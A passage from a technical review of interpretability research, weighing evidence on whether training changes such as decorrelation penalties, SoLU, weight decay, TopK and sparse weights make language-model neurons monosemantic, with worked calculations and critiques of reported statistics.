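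Even perfectly monosemantic neurons could incur a high penalty. Suppose one neuron responds only to French and another only to dogs. A French text about dogs activates both equally, and a French text on another subject activates only the first, so the cosine similarity between the two texts' activation vectors is 0.71. The penalty pushes these vectors apart even though the texts share a feature.

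Yan and colleagues justify the term with the linear toy model of Elhage and colleagues, in which orthogonal feature directions give uncorrelated activations if the inputs are uncorrelated. That argument concerns superposition and does not address whether features line up with neurons. They also took their activations from a linear part of the gated layer, before multiplication by the gate. No activation function acts directly on those values, so there is less reason to treat their individual coordinates as meaningful units than there is for the neurons' final outputs.

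Their other evidence has similar problems. For GPT-2 they used a proxy from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the product of a neuron's bias and the length of its input weights. In an idealised case with *n* mutually exclusive features arranged in a plane, this product is

cos(2π/*n*) / (cos(2π/*n*) − 1)

The product equals about 0.33 for three features, 0 for four and −1 for six, so a lower product suggests more features. DPO raised the product in early layers and lowered it in later ones. But in the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases, so this proxy would rank them in the wrong order.

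To check interpretability, Yan and colleagues listed the vocabulary tokens most closely associated with prominent neurons. In a model trained with the decorrelation penalty, the tokens were mostly opaque word fragments in the first layer and words such as "killed" and "destroyed" in the last. Because this difference is between layers of one model, showing that the penalty helped would require a comparison with the same layers of a model trained without it.

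A simpler explanation for the better answers, and one that Yan and colleagues themselves argue for, is that the penalty keeps the model from overfitting the preference data. The datasets are small, and decorrelation under plain DPO rose quickly and then fell as training continued. The penalty slowed that fall.

### The case for inhibiting monosemantic neurons

*Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes suppressing monosemantic neurons during training to improve performance, on the hypothesis that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer of them.

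In Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, disabling a neuron specific to French raised the loss on French text, but less in the larger models. Redundancy would explain this difference as well as less specialised neurons would. If a large model has ten monosemantic neurons for French and a small one has only one, removing one does less damage in the large model, even though its neurons are just as specialised.

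The method needs a score that is cheap to compute during training. Wang and colleagues take a neuron's current activation, subtract its past average, square the difference and divide by its past variance. Consider a neuron that outputs 1 on a fraction *p* of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its score when it fires is

(1 − *p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = (1 − *p*)/*p*

This score is 99 for a neuron that fires on 1 percent of inputs and 9 for one that fires on 10 percent, regardless of what those inputs contain. A neuron that responds to ten unrelated features, each present in 0.1 percent of inputs and never together, also scores 99, while a perfectly monosemantic neuron for a feature present in 10 percent of inputs scores 9. The score measures how rare and extreme a neuron's activity is, so suppressing high-scoring neurons means suppressing rare firing.

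According to a proof by Wang and colleagues, simply blocking these neurons backfires because training then makes them more monosemantic. Their method, Reverse Deactivation, aims to train the earlier layers to activate the neuron less on the input in question, and the later layers to work when the neuron is inactive. The training of the later layers resembles dropout, which favours features spread over many neurons, but it targets unusually strong activations. Wang and colleagues report that the method performed well on language, image and physics-simulation tasks with several kinds of network, including the older language model BERT.

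Yan and colleagues present their results as evidence against this hypothesis. They point out that the proxy based on biases and input weights does not vary consistently with model size. Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B by this measure, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. This weakens the argument from scale, but it doesn't show that suppressing neurons fails to help, because Yan and colleagues compared existing models and did not repeat the suppression experiments.

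The two proposals are also compatible, since they use different meanings of monosemanticity. If French and dogs each occur in 1 percent of inputs, never together, and each feature has its own neuron, the score of Wang and colleagues is 99 when either neuron fires. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features and lowers that score to about 50, but it does not change the decorrelation measure of Yan and colleagues. A network could therefore become less monosemantic by one measure while keeping or even improving its value on the other.

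The training conditions differ as well. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with at least 7 billion parameters on small preference datasets, where overfitting is a serious risk. Wang and colleagues applied their method to various smaller architectures and judged it by ordinary task performance. Spreading a feature over several neurons may help a network that relies too much on a few of them, and separating the activations for different inputs may help one that is memorising a small dataset. Neither result shows how a penalty would change the number of interpretable neurons.

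### Sparse fine-tuning and robustness

A more modest claim is that monosemantic representations are more robust to noisy or limited data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Interpretability*, mainly on image models but also in one experiment with a language model. For the language model, they modified LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small additional matrices. Their version, MonoLoRA, encourages zeros in the intermediate activations.

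They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and following instructions (Dolly). Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so they also had two other models judge its answers to potentially harmful prompts. In the table, lower safety scores are better.

| Task and model | Task score | Safety score, ShieldGemma | Safety score, Beavertails | Zeros on task data |
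|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, before fine-tuning | 88.65 | 4.83 | 20.90 | – |
| SST-2, LoRA | 92.78 | 7.90 | 20.60 | 0% |
| SST-2, MonoLoRA | 94.84 | 3.53 | 20.00 | 37% |
| Dolly, before fine-tuning | 10.21 | 4.83 | 20.90 | – |
| Dolly, LoRA | 14.08 | 6.12 | 23.80 | 0% |
| Dolly, MonoLoRA | 14.48 | 6.04 | 22.60 | 40% |

MonoLoRA did better in every comparison. The only large difference was on SST-2 with ShieldGemma as the judge, where the score fell from 7.90 to 3.53. On Dolly, the same judge's scores were almost unchanged. The table doesn't report the spread over random seeds, so the smaller differences could be noise.

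The share of zeros was the only evidence that MonoLoRA made anything more monosemantic, and it is open to the same objections as sparsity in the models built for speed. The added matrices also changed only the query and value maps of the attention layers, so the experiment did not directly test MLP neurons. Another plausible explanation is that MonoLoRA makes smaller changes to the model and so preserves more of its earlier safety training. A control run with ordinary LoRA, shortened or scaled down until it changes the model by the same amount, could distinguish this explanation from greater monosemanticity.

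Zhang and colleagues connect their results to theory through the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 40 features in 20 dimensions. In this model, the "monosemantic" network represents only 20 of the features and ignores the others. With clean training labels, a classifier that had to name the strongest feature reached an accuracy of 0.50 on this network and 0.58 on one with superposition. With 90 percent of the labels wrong, the monosemantic network did better, at 0.31 against 0.26. A language model that gained robustness by dropping features in this way would fail a matched-loss comparison.

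### Weight decay and the amount of superposition

Weight decay differs from an L1 penalty on activations in which features it removes. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, take one feature that is present with probability *p*, always at strength 1, and has a dimension to itself with weight *w*. The network uses the weight twice, so its output is *w*² and the expected error is *p*(1 − *w*²)². If weight decay adds γ*w*² to the loss, the best value is

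*w*² = 1 − γ/(2*p*)

or zero if *p* is below γ/2. For γ = 0.01, the network stores a feature present in 10 percent of inputs at 95 percent of its strength and one present in 1 percent at half strength, and it drops every feature rarer than 0.5 percent.

Weight decay penalizes a feature's weights equally however seldom the network uses the feature, so the network loses rare features first. An L1 penalty on activations applies only when the feature is present. Both the penalty and the error are then proportional to *p*, the probability that the feature is present, so *p* cancels out and rare features are at no disadvantage to common ones. This difference is considerable for a language model, which has many very rare features.

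Liu, Liu and Gore used weight decay to control superposition in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the scaling study described at the beginning. With strong decay, their toy network represents mainly the most frequent features, and their directions overlap little. The loss then comes from the features the network leaves out, and it follows a power law in the network's width only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law. With weak decay, or with negative decay, which makes weights grow, the network represents far more features than it has dimensions. The squared cosine between two random directions in *m* dimensions averages 1/*m*, so interference, and therefore the loss, falls roughly as 1/*m* for many frequency distributions.

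In the language-model part of the study, each token has its own direction in the output layer. These directions must overlap because there are more tokens than dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2, for instance, has 50,257 tokens but a width of 768. The measured overlaps and the decline of the loss with width both fit the toy network's behaviour under strong superposition.

The fit shows which regime the output layers are in, but not what a language model would look like after training with ten times the usual weight decay, because Liu, Liu and Gore varied the decay only in the toy network. Developers normally train language models with some weight decay, so the fit does suggest that the usual amount is too small to prevent superposition in the output layer.

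Stronger weight decay is also unlikely to align features with MLP neurons. Rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so the penalty is the same for the aligned and rotated versions of French and dogs. Decay could reduce polysemanticity indirectly, by making the network drop features until the remaining ones no longer have to share neurons. Normalisation may weaken this effect in a transformer. If decay shrinks everything written to the residual stream by the same factor, RMSNorm restores the original scale before the next layer.

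An experimenter could test this by training small transformers from scratch at several weight decay settings and rating MLP neurons from checkpoints with equal loss. Rare words would need a separate evaluation, because the toy network drops the rarest features first.

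## The SoLU activation function, tested up to 50 billion parameters

An L1 penalty discourages a network from spreading a feature over many neurons. An activation function can have a similar effect without adding a term to the loss. In *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022), Elhage and colleagues replaced the GeLU in the MLP layers of transformers with a function they called SoLU. Their largest model had about 50 billion parameters, far more than the models that Cetin and colleagues or Yan and colleagues used.

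The paper appeared a few months before *Toy Models of Superposition* and the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, so it is an analogous test of the toy results, not a replication. The idea for SoLU came from an informal version of the shortage explanation, not from a toy experiment. When Jermyn and colleagues later tried SoLU in their network, they got no clear results.

### How SoLU favours single neurons

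GeLU multiplies each neuron's input *x* by roughly sigmoid(1.7*x*), a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that neuron. SoLU uses a softmax instead, which depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · *e*^(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*x*ⱼ)

The softmax factors of all neurons add up to 1, so a large input to one neuron reduces the factors of the others. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with four neurons. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). With (4, 1, 4, 1), the large values suppress the small ones, giving about (2, 0, 2, 0).

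The first two inputs differ in length, so it is fairer to compare (4, 0, 0, 0) with (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length. SoLU turns (2, 2, 2, 2) into (½, ½, ½, ½), which has length 1, while its output for (4, 0, 0, 0) has length 3.8. A feature aligned with a single neuron therefore has almost four times as much effect on the next layer, which creates an incentive to align features with neurons during training.

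The last example also shows a drawback. Each neuron with an input of 4 keeps only half of it because the other is active too. If one neuron represents French and another represents dogs, a French text about dogs produces a weaker signal in both, even though both neurons are monosemantic.

How much of its input a neuron keeps also depends on the size of the layer. The open SoLU model that *Neuron to Graph* (2023) analyses has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If one of them has an input of 4 and the rest have inputs of zero, it keeps less than 2 percent of its input. It needs an input of about 8 to keep half. At the start of training, when all inputs are small, such a layer would output values close to zero.

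### Performance with and without LayerNorm

SoLU alone made the models considerably worse. In preliminary experiments, they performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts a layer's mean activation from every neuron and divides the result by the standard deviation. (It also applies a learned scale and offset, which do not matter here.)

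With this addition, the SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary ones. The experimenters trained pairs of models from 1 to 64 layers, each pair with about four times as many parameters as the last. Each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the largest performed like one 1.01 times its size. In most pairs the losses differed by no more than 0.01, compared with total losses between 1.6 and 3. SoLU slowed training by less than 1 percent, so the two models in each pair also used nearly the same compute. The experimenters had not tuned any settings for SoLU, so these results may understate its performance.

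Results on seven sets of downstream tasks were also similar overall. SoLU seemed better at arithmetic, and the ordinary models seemed better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A model that dropped its rarest features would probably do worse on obscure facts, so the TriviaQA result could be a sign of that loss. But a difference on one task out of seven is weak evidence, and Elhage and colleagues saw no overall trend.

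"Softmax Linear Units" interprets the initial loss of performance, and its recovery once the model could use superposition again, as circumstantial evidence for the shortage explanation. The loss and recovery have at least two other explanations. The layer's output may have been too small for training to work well, which is why the researchers originally added LayerNorm. LayerNorm could also have helped monosemantic neurons by making up for the strength they lose when several are active at once.

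Multiplying the SoLU output by one learned number per layer would help separate these explanations. This would correct the average size of the output, but it could not strengthen the weak activations on one token without also strengthening the strong ones on another. If performance recovered, the size of the output was probably the problem.

### The ratings and their sampling error

Elhage and colleagues ran their blinded ratings on 60 neurons from each model, at 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons were rated interpretable without SoLU and about 60 percent with it. At 64 layers, the shares were 33 percent and 42 percent, or about 20 and 25 of the 60 neurons.

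The researchers also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but kept its usual activation function. The share that seemed interpretable was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra LayerNorm alone.

The paper does not give standard errors for these comparisons, so the table gives rough estimates from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions. These assume that every rated neuron is an independent random draw and that the shares of 35 and 60 percent hold at each of the four smaller sizes.

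| Comparison | Difference, in percentage points | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU against ordinary, one size up to 40 layers | 25 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| SoLU against ordinary, four smaller sizes combined | 25 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| SoLU against ordinary, 64 layers | 9 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Gain at the four smaller sizes against gain at 64 layers | 16 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| LayerNorm alone against ordinary, 16 layers | about 12.5 | 8.9 | 1.4 |

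The improvement in the smaller models is far too large to be due to chance. In the 64-layer model, the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to the full gain of 25 points. Elhage and colleagues describe a "sharp transition" at around 50 billion parameters, but the gain fell by only 1.6 standard errors. The share of interpretable SoLU neurons is somewhat stronger evidence of a change. It fell from 60 to 42 percent, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors compared with the four smaller models combined. But a single model with 60 rated neurons is still weak evidence for a claim about scale.

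The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests because the three raters differed in strictness, so their ratings are not fully independent, and because only one model of each kind was trained at each size. To get better data, raters could rate about 290 neurons from each of four models, a SoLU model and an ordinary one at each of two sizes. This would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 25 to 9 points. At one to two minutes per neuron, it would take only 19 to 38 hours.

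Elhage and colleagues do not know why the gain shrank, if it did. They suggest, among other explanations, that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater cannot recognise in a minute or two. The neurons would then still be interpretable, but not easily. The concepts in the 64-layer model did seem more sophisticated to them. If this explanation is right, the share should be lower in the ordinary 64-layer model too, but it hardly changed. With 60 neurons, though, a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed.

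*Softmax Linear Units* also suggests that greater depth, or the way very deep models train, weakens the effect of SoLU. A more specific possibility is that larger models would gain the most from avoiding its effects, since SoLU without LayerNorm hurt them most.

A difference in the software could also have contributed. One processor could not hold a layer's activations in the larger models, so the experimenters split the softmax and the LayerNorm into blocks, and neurons competed only with others in the same block. In informal experiments, splitting them this way had no substantial effect on performance or interpretability.

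### How LayerNorm can restore what SoLU suppresses

The extra LayerNorm might let the model keep using features that do not line up with neurons. In an example with eight neurons, one feature has neuron 5 to itself and gives it an input of 8. Another is spread over neurons 1 to 4 and gives each an input of 1.

| Active features | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | 7.98 on neuron 5, 0 elsewhere | 2.65 on neuron 5, −0.38 elsewhere |
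| Spread feature | 0.18 on neurons 1 to 4, 0 elsewhere | 1 on neurons 1 to 4, −1 elsewhere |
| Both | 7.96 on neuron 5, below 0.001 elsewhere | 2.65 on neuron 5, −0.38 elsewhere |

When the spread feature is active alone, SoLU reduces its activations to 0.18, about 44 times smaller than the activation of neuron 5 in the first row. But the layer's standard deviation is also small, and LayerNorm divides by it, which makes the activations large again. After LayerNorm, the spread feature has as much total effect as the single-neuron feature. LayerNorm would have produced exactly the same output without SoLU, so the suppression makes no difference to the next layer.

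When both features are active, neuron 5 determines the standard deviation, and the spread feature almost disappears. The difference between neurons 1 to 4 and the silent neurons falls from 2 to about 0.0003. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features, where features that line up with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when no such feature is active.

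They also point out that the softmax denominator has no effect on what the finished model computes, because it divides every neuron in the layer by the same number and LayerNorm removes any common factor. Training with *x* · *e*^*x* instead of SoLU would therefore give the same model, apart from rounding and the tiny constant that LayerNorm usually adds to its denominator. SoLU's effect comes from the exponential, which increases large inputs much more than small ones.

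The denominator does affect the ratings, which used activations from before the LayerNorm. It gives a neuron a high value on tokens where few other neurons have large inputs, and these may be the tokens on which its meaning is clearest. If the raters had seen examples chosen by the size of *x* · *e*^*x*, they might have judged the same neurons differently. Rating neurons by their activations after the LayerNorm would avoid this problem and be closer to what the next layer receives.

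Elhage and colleagues compared text examples from before and after LayerNorm, across the whole range of activation strengths, for a variety of neurons that seemed interpretable. After LayerNorm, many more examples did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning, especially among the weak activations. One of the researchers then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", mainly in descriptions of body parts. When this neuron was only weakly active, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm. The paper calls the experiment informal, and the researcher knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after, but Elhage and colleagues believe the difference is real because it was so striking.

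We would expect these observations if LayerNorm restores hidden features. However, LayerNorm rescales activations by an amount that depends on the token, so it also changes which examples count as weak. Some unrelated activations could appear after LayerNorm even if the model didn't use them. Showing that the model uses them would require removing the weak activations and measuring how much worse its predictions become.

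*Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) reports hackathon experiments on an open SoLU model with one layer. The researchers removed activations that were among the weakest 10 percent before LayerNorm and found none whose removal raised the loss by an unusual amount. They also picked out tokens on which the layer mattered but no neuron stood out, and LayerNorm did not seem to amplify these tokens more than others.

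Bagiński and colleagues found no compelling evidence for the hypothesis, but warned that they had not carefully checked their results. Their tests could also have missed the effect. They seem to have removed activations one at a time, and if a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, removing one of them has little effect. To measure amplification, they compared the average activation before and after LayerNorm. But LayerNorm subtracts the average, so the average afterwards depends only on the learned scale and offset. A better test would be to remove all the weak activations on a token together and compare the damage with the same test on a GeLU model.

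Later papers often treat the hypothesis as settled. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) says that SoLU pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and the LayerNorm without eliminating it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the same account to argue that constraining one part of a network may not remove the network's incentive for superposition, and that researchers should constrain the whole network. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it in SoLU models is still mostly informal inspection by Elhage and colleagues.

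### A practical gain or a false sense of understanding

Elhage and colleagues consider SoLU an improvement overall, mainly because it let them understand neurons they had failed to understand before. Despite considerable effort, they had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any ordinary model. In SoLU models they quickly found early neurons that combine word fragments or recognise a word in a particular language. Three separate neurons responded to "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Middle layers had more abstract neurons, including one for numbers that count people. Some late neurons helped to spell out words, such as one that fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers".

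In a one-layer model, they could check such an interpretation against the neuron's effect on the output. One neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. It made random-looking mixed-case strings more likely as the next token and common English words less likely. This is better evidence than a list of the examples that activate the neuron most, because it shows how the neuron affects the model's predictions. But the exploration was informal and covered only SoLU models, so it doesn't show how many such neurons an equally careful search would find in ordinary models.

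The same exploration suggests why polysemanticity may return as models grow. One neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model sometimes seemed to split into several in a larger model, each for a particular character. If larger models keep splitting features this way, adding neurons will not necessarily give every feature its own neuron.

SoLU may make some features clear by making others harder to find. Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had found all the features. Their later doubts about rating top examples apply here too, since the hidden features would not affect those examples.

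How serious this is depends on what a researcher wants from interpretability. Someone studying how a model recognises German words benefits from neurons that respond only to German, even if other features remain hidden. For someone trying to show that a model has no feature for deceiving its users, SoLU could be worse than GeLU, because failing to find a readable neuron for deception would seem more reassuring than it should.

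The best evidence on transfer from SoLU is the comparison at matched loss, which shows that two language models can predict equally well and still differ in how many of their neurons people can interpret from strong activations. Jermyn and colleagues found the same in toy networks, where they could also test each neuron's response to every feature. The SoLU ratings don't show whether the neurons have fewer meanings or only weaker secondary ones.

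### Later tests on open models

Neel Nanda, who worked on the SoLU paper, later released small open models for continuing this work. They come in pairs with one to four layers. The models in each pair started with the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order, but one uses SoLU and the other GeLU. In his list of open problems, *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, he proposes repeating the ratings on these models, finding a better metric, and comparing GeLU with ReLU in the same way. There appears to be no published repeat of the ratings.

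*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) also compared the three- and four-layer pairs by joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other, with a trained linear map between the residual streams, and measuring the combined model's loss. At every layer tested, SoLU layers followed by GeLU layers did worse than GeLU layers followed by SoLU layers. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a layer can represent. If so, the SoLU models would have a drawback that their overall loss does not show.

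Another possible explanation is that later SoLU layers are easier to connect to anything, since SoLU models had less trouble than GeLU models when joined to themselves. Brown and colleagues note that joining the two kinds of model, in either order, did more damage than joining a GeLU model to itself, so difficulty in training the map cannot explain all of the damage. This shows that the two kinds of model represent text differently, but not why one order is worse. The models had at most 13 million parameters, and the researchers do not know whether the result holds in much larger ones.

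OpenAI's 2023 study *Language models can explain neurons in language models* provides some independent support for the claim that activation functions matter. Researchers had GPT-4 describe neurons and scored the descriptions automatically. Training models with different activation functions improved the scores, although polysemantic neurons can also score well.

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* seems at first to contradict the SoLU results. It compares six activation functions in the compression model of *Toy Models of Superposition*. SoLU led to superposition at every level of sparsity. With 200 features in 20 dimensions, it reportedly packed nearly 20 features into each dimension when features were rare. GeLU and SiLU usually combined at most two features on one coordinate, with one of them dominant.

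The figure for SoLU cannot be a literal count of features per dimension, since 200 features in 20 dimensions make at most 10 per dimension. The measure probably gives more weight to features with long weight vectors, and a network with SoLU needs large weights because SoLU shrinks its output. More importantly, the experiment applied each function to the reconstructed features rather than the hidden layer. SoLU therefore made the output features compete, even though the network has to reconstruct every feature that is present, and several may be present at once. In a language model, SoLU makes hidden neurons compete instead, so the toy result is weak evidence about whether it works in language models.

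### Gated and TopK activations

SoLU did not become standard. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU transformers as uncommon, and counts this as a limitation of the automated method in *Neuron to Graph*, which researchers developed on a SoLU model. Many developers moved to gated functions. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) lists OLMo and Llama as using SwiGLU and Gemma as using GeGLU, a version with GeLU in the gate.

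The SoLU ratings have no direct counterpart for gated neurons. Either of the two weighted sums in a gated neuron can be positive or negative. *GLUScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting them, therefore shows separate text examples for each of the four sign combinations, which sometimes have quite different functions. A rater who saw only the largest positive outputs would miss some of these functions. To repeat the SoLU experiment on a current architecture, researchers would need to rate all four combinations and decide whether to apply the softmax to the gate alone.

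*TopK Language Models* (2025) proposes stricter competition between neurons than SoLU creates. It replaces the activation function in selected layers with TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. The paper reports that individual neurons then represent specific concepts, such as "work", and that researchers can follow how these neurons form during training.

In SoLU models, LayerNorm may recover features from small activations by rescaling them, so that a value of 0.18 becomes large again. TopK prevents this by setting all but the *k* largest activations to exactly zero, since rescaling cannot recover differences among zeros. A feature spread over a few neurons can still pass through if those neurons are among the *k* largest. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even when only one could be active at a time, so TopK does not ensure that each neuron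 has a single meaning.

Changing the architecture may also be less necessary than it seemed in 2022. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied MLP neurons in language models without changing how the models were trained. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control behaviour on the subject-verb agreement benchmark of Marks and colleagues, who had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of a model's behaviour. In another task, small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

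Arora and colleagues conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing these computations as the units of sparse autoencoders. Many neurons in these small circuits may still be polysemantic. But if a better method of finding the relevant neurons can make ordinary models this much easier to analyse, a new activation function has to improve on that result, not just on the 35 percent of neurons that raters could interpret in a minute or two.

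## Wider layers, sparse weights and expert layers

SoLU changes how a fixed number of neurons compete. If neurons are polysemantic because a layer has too few of them, adding neurons is a more obvious remedy, and the main obstacle is the extra computation required.

### More neurons in the toy network

Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of neurons in their toy network while keeping its 512 features and 64 inputs. The loss fell as the layer grew to 512 neurons, one per feature, and then barely changed. Beyond that point, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising, but their share of the layer did not. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised this share in the widest networks. This is more plausible because they made the batch size inversely proportional to the width, so a network with 1,024 neurons saw half as many samples per step as one with 512.

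Starting the biases negative produced more monosemantic neurons than starting them near zero in a network of the same width, but the effect on the loss depended on the width. With 16 to 128 neurons, the two losses were indistinguishable. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, the more monosemantic network had a slightly higher loss, and with more than 512 it had a slightly lower one.

This pattern fits the shortage explanation. If each of 256 neurons responds to a single feature, at least half of the features have no neuron, and a network whose neurons each respond to several features can do better. With 1,024 neurons, every feature can have its own. Jermyn and colleagues hold this view only weakly. They also write that negative biases make a network more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even when features outnumber neurons, which does not quite fit the small increase they found at 256 and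 384 neurons.

Above 512 neurons, a wider toy network has cleaner neurons at about the same loss, but it uses more compute. Each neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so doubling the neurons doubles the compute. The increase could be large in a language model, though nobody knows the real ratio of features to neurons. If the OLMo-type model's 8,192-neuron MLP layers had eight features per neuron, matching Bricken and colleagues' ratio of directions to neurons, giving each feature its own neuron would take 65,536 neurons per layer and raise the number of weights per layer from about 50 million to 400 million.

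### Fixed random connections

Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute needed for wider layers by removing connections. Before training, they randomly chose which connections each linear layer would have (an Erdős–Rényi graph), and this pattern stayed fixed. Even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably, and at equal compute, a narrower dense network did better than a wider sparse one. They called the attempt naive and thought a more sophisticated method might work.

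A rough calculation suggests why it failed. In the toy network, each feature is spread over all 64 inputs. Suppose a neuron receives a random quarter of them and weights each in proportion to how strongly the feature it detects appears in that input. The signal from that feature falls to a quarter, but typical interference falls only to a half, so interference relative to a full-strength feature rises from about 0.2 to about 0.4. Extra neurons cannot fully make up for this, because each one applies its threshold to its own noisy signal before the network adds their outputs.

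Choosing which connections to keep would help a good deal. If the entries of the projection matrix are normally distributed, the largest quarter of a feature's 64 entries account for about 72 percent of its squared length. A neuron that kept those connections would have relative interference of only about 0.24.

Another advantage of a transformer over the toy network is that it learns its embeddings and what its earlier layers write to the residual stream, whereas the toy network's input projection is fixed. The transformer can therefore put a feature on a few residual channels (coordinates of the stream), where a neuron with few connections can detect it.

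### Learning which weights to keep

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used both of these advantages in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero.

At each training step, the AdamW optimizer updates every weight, including those currently at zero. The procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Gradients and the optimizer's running averages cover all the weights, so a zeroed weight can return if an update makes its absolute value large enough to be kept. Training starts with dense matrices and steadily reduces the number of nonzero weights over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains, which would be about four connections for a neuron with 4,096 possible inputs.

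Besides having sparse weights, the models keep only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values at many points in the network. This mild limit improved the tradeoff between loss and circuit size, but a much stricter one made it worse. The models also have very small attention heads, and they include a dense table of which token tends to follow which so that the sparse weights do not have to store this information.

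The example with French and dogs shows why a limit on the number of nonzero weights can favour monosemantic neurons. Suppose one residual channel holds the French feature and another holds the dog feature. If each feature has its own neuron, the two neurons need two incoming weights. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron needs one weight for each channel, which makes four. The limit therefore favours the first arrangement, whereas weight decay penalises both equally.

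The limit also makes it meaningful to ask what a single residual channel represents, because rotating the residual stream would fill the sparse matrices with nonzero weights.

Polysemantic neurons are still possible, however. A neuron that reads the French and dog channels and writes to two outputs uses four weights, as many as two separate neurons with one input and one output each. The weight limit therefore doesn't favor either arrangement. Training favors separate neurons only because sharing one causes interference, which raises the loss.

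### Smaller circuits and a readable example

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with a single or a double quote, and in another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss with every unit outside it held at its average activation.

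On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar loss on the training distribution. Disabling only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the model depended on them.

Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between the units in the circuit, so the 16-fold reduction does not mean that the circuits have 16 times fewer neurons. A dense matrix connecting ten inputs to ten neurons has 100 edges, while a sparse one might have only 20. Part of the reduction may therefore follow directly from making the weights sparse.

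The circuit for closing quotes is more convincing because the researchers worked out what each part does. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the current position, where it makes the matching closing quote more likely.

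This circuit has 12 units and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have a total of 41 edges to the rest of the model, which limits what else each could do. When Gao and colleagues checked the units on the whole training distribution, only some responded to exactly one thing.

A second circuit decides whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence, though from only one task, that sparse and dense models can solve a task in the same way.

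The closest counterpart to the toy width result is Gao and colleagues' finding that making a model wider, with the number of nonzero weights fixed, lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. The comparison with Jermyn and colleagues' toy network is imperfect because the residual stream also became wider, whereas the toy network always had 64 inputs. Making the weights sparser at a fixed width also made the circuits smaller, but it raised the loss.

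### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The circuit comparison therefore matches the models on loss but not on compute.

Better software would reduce the gap but could not close it. Graphics processors multiply matrices in dense blocks, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, the units built for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Training also requires extra computation, because the procedure computes gradients for all the weights to decide which to keep. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse-weight models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

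They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, which is a drawback for applying the method to large language models, since they train on far more text.

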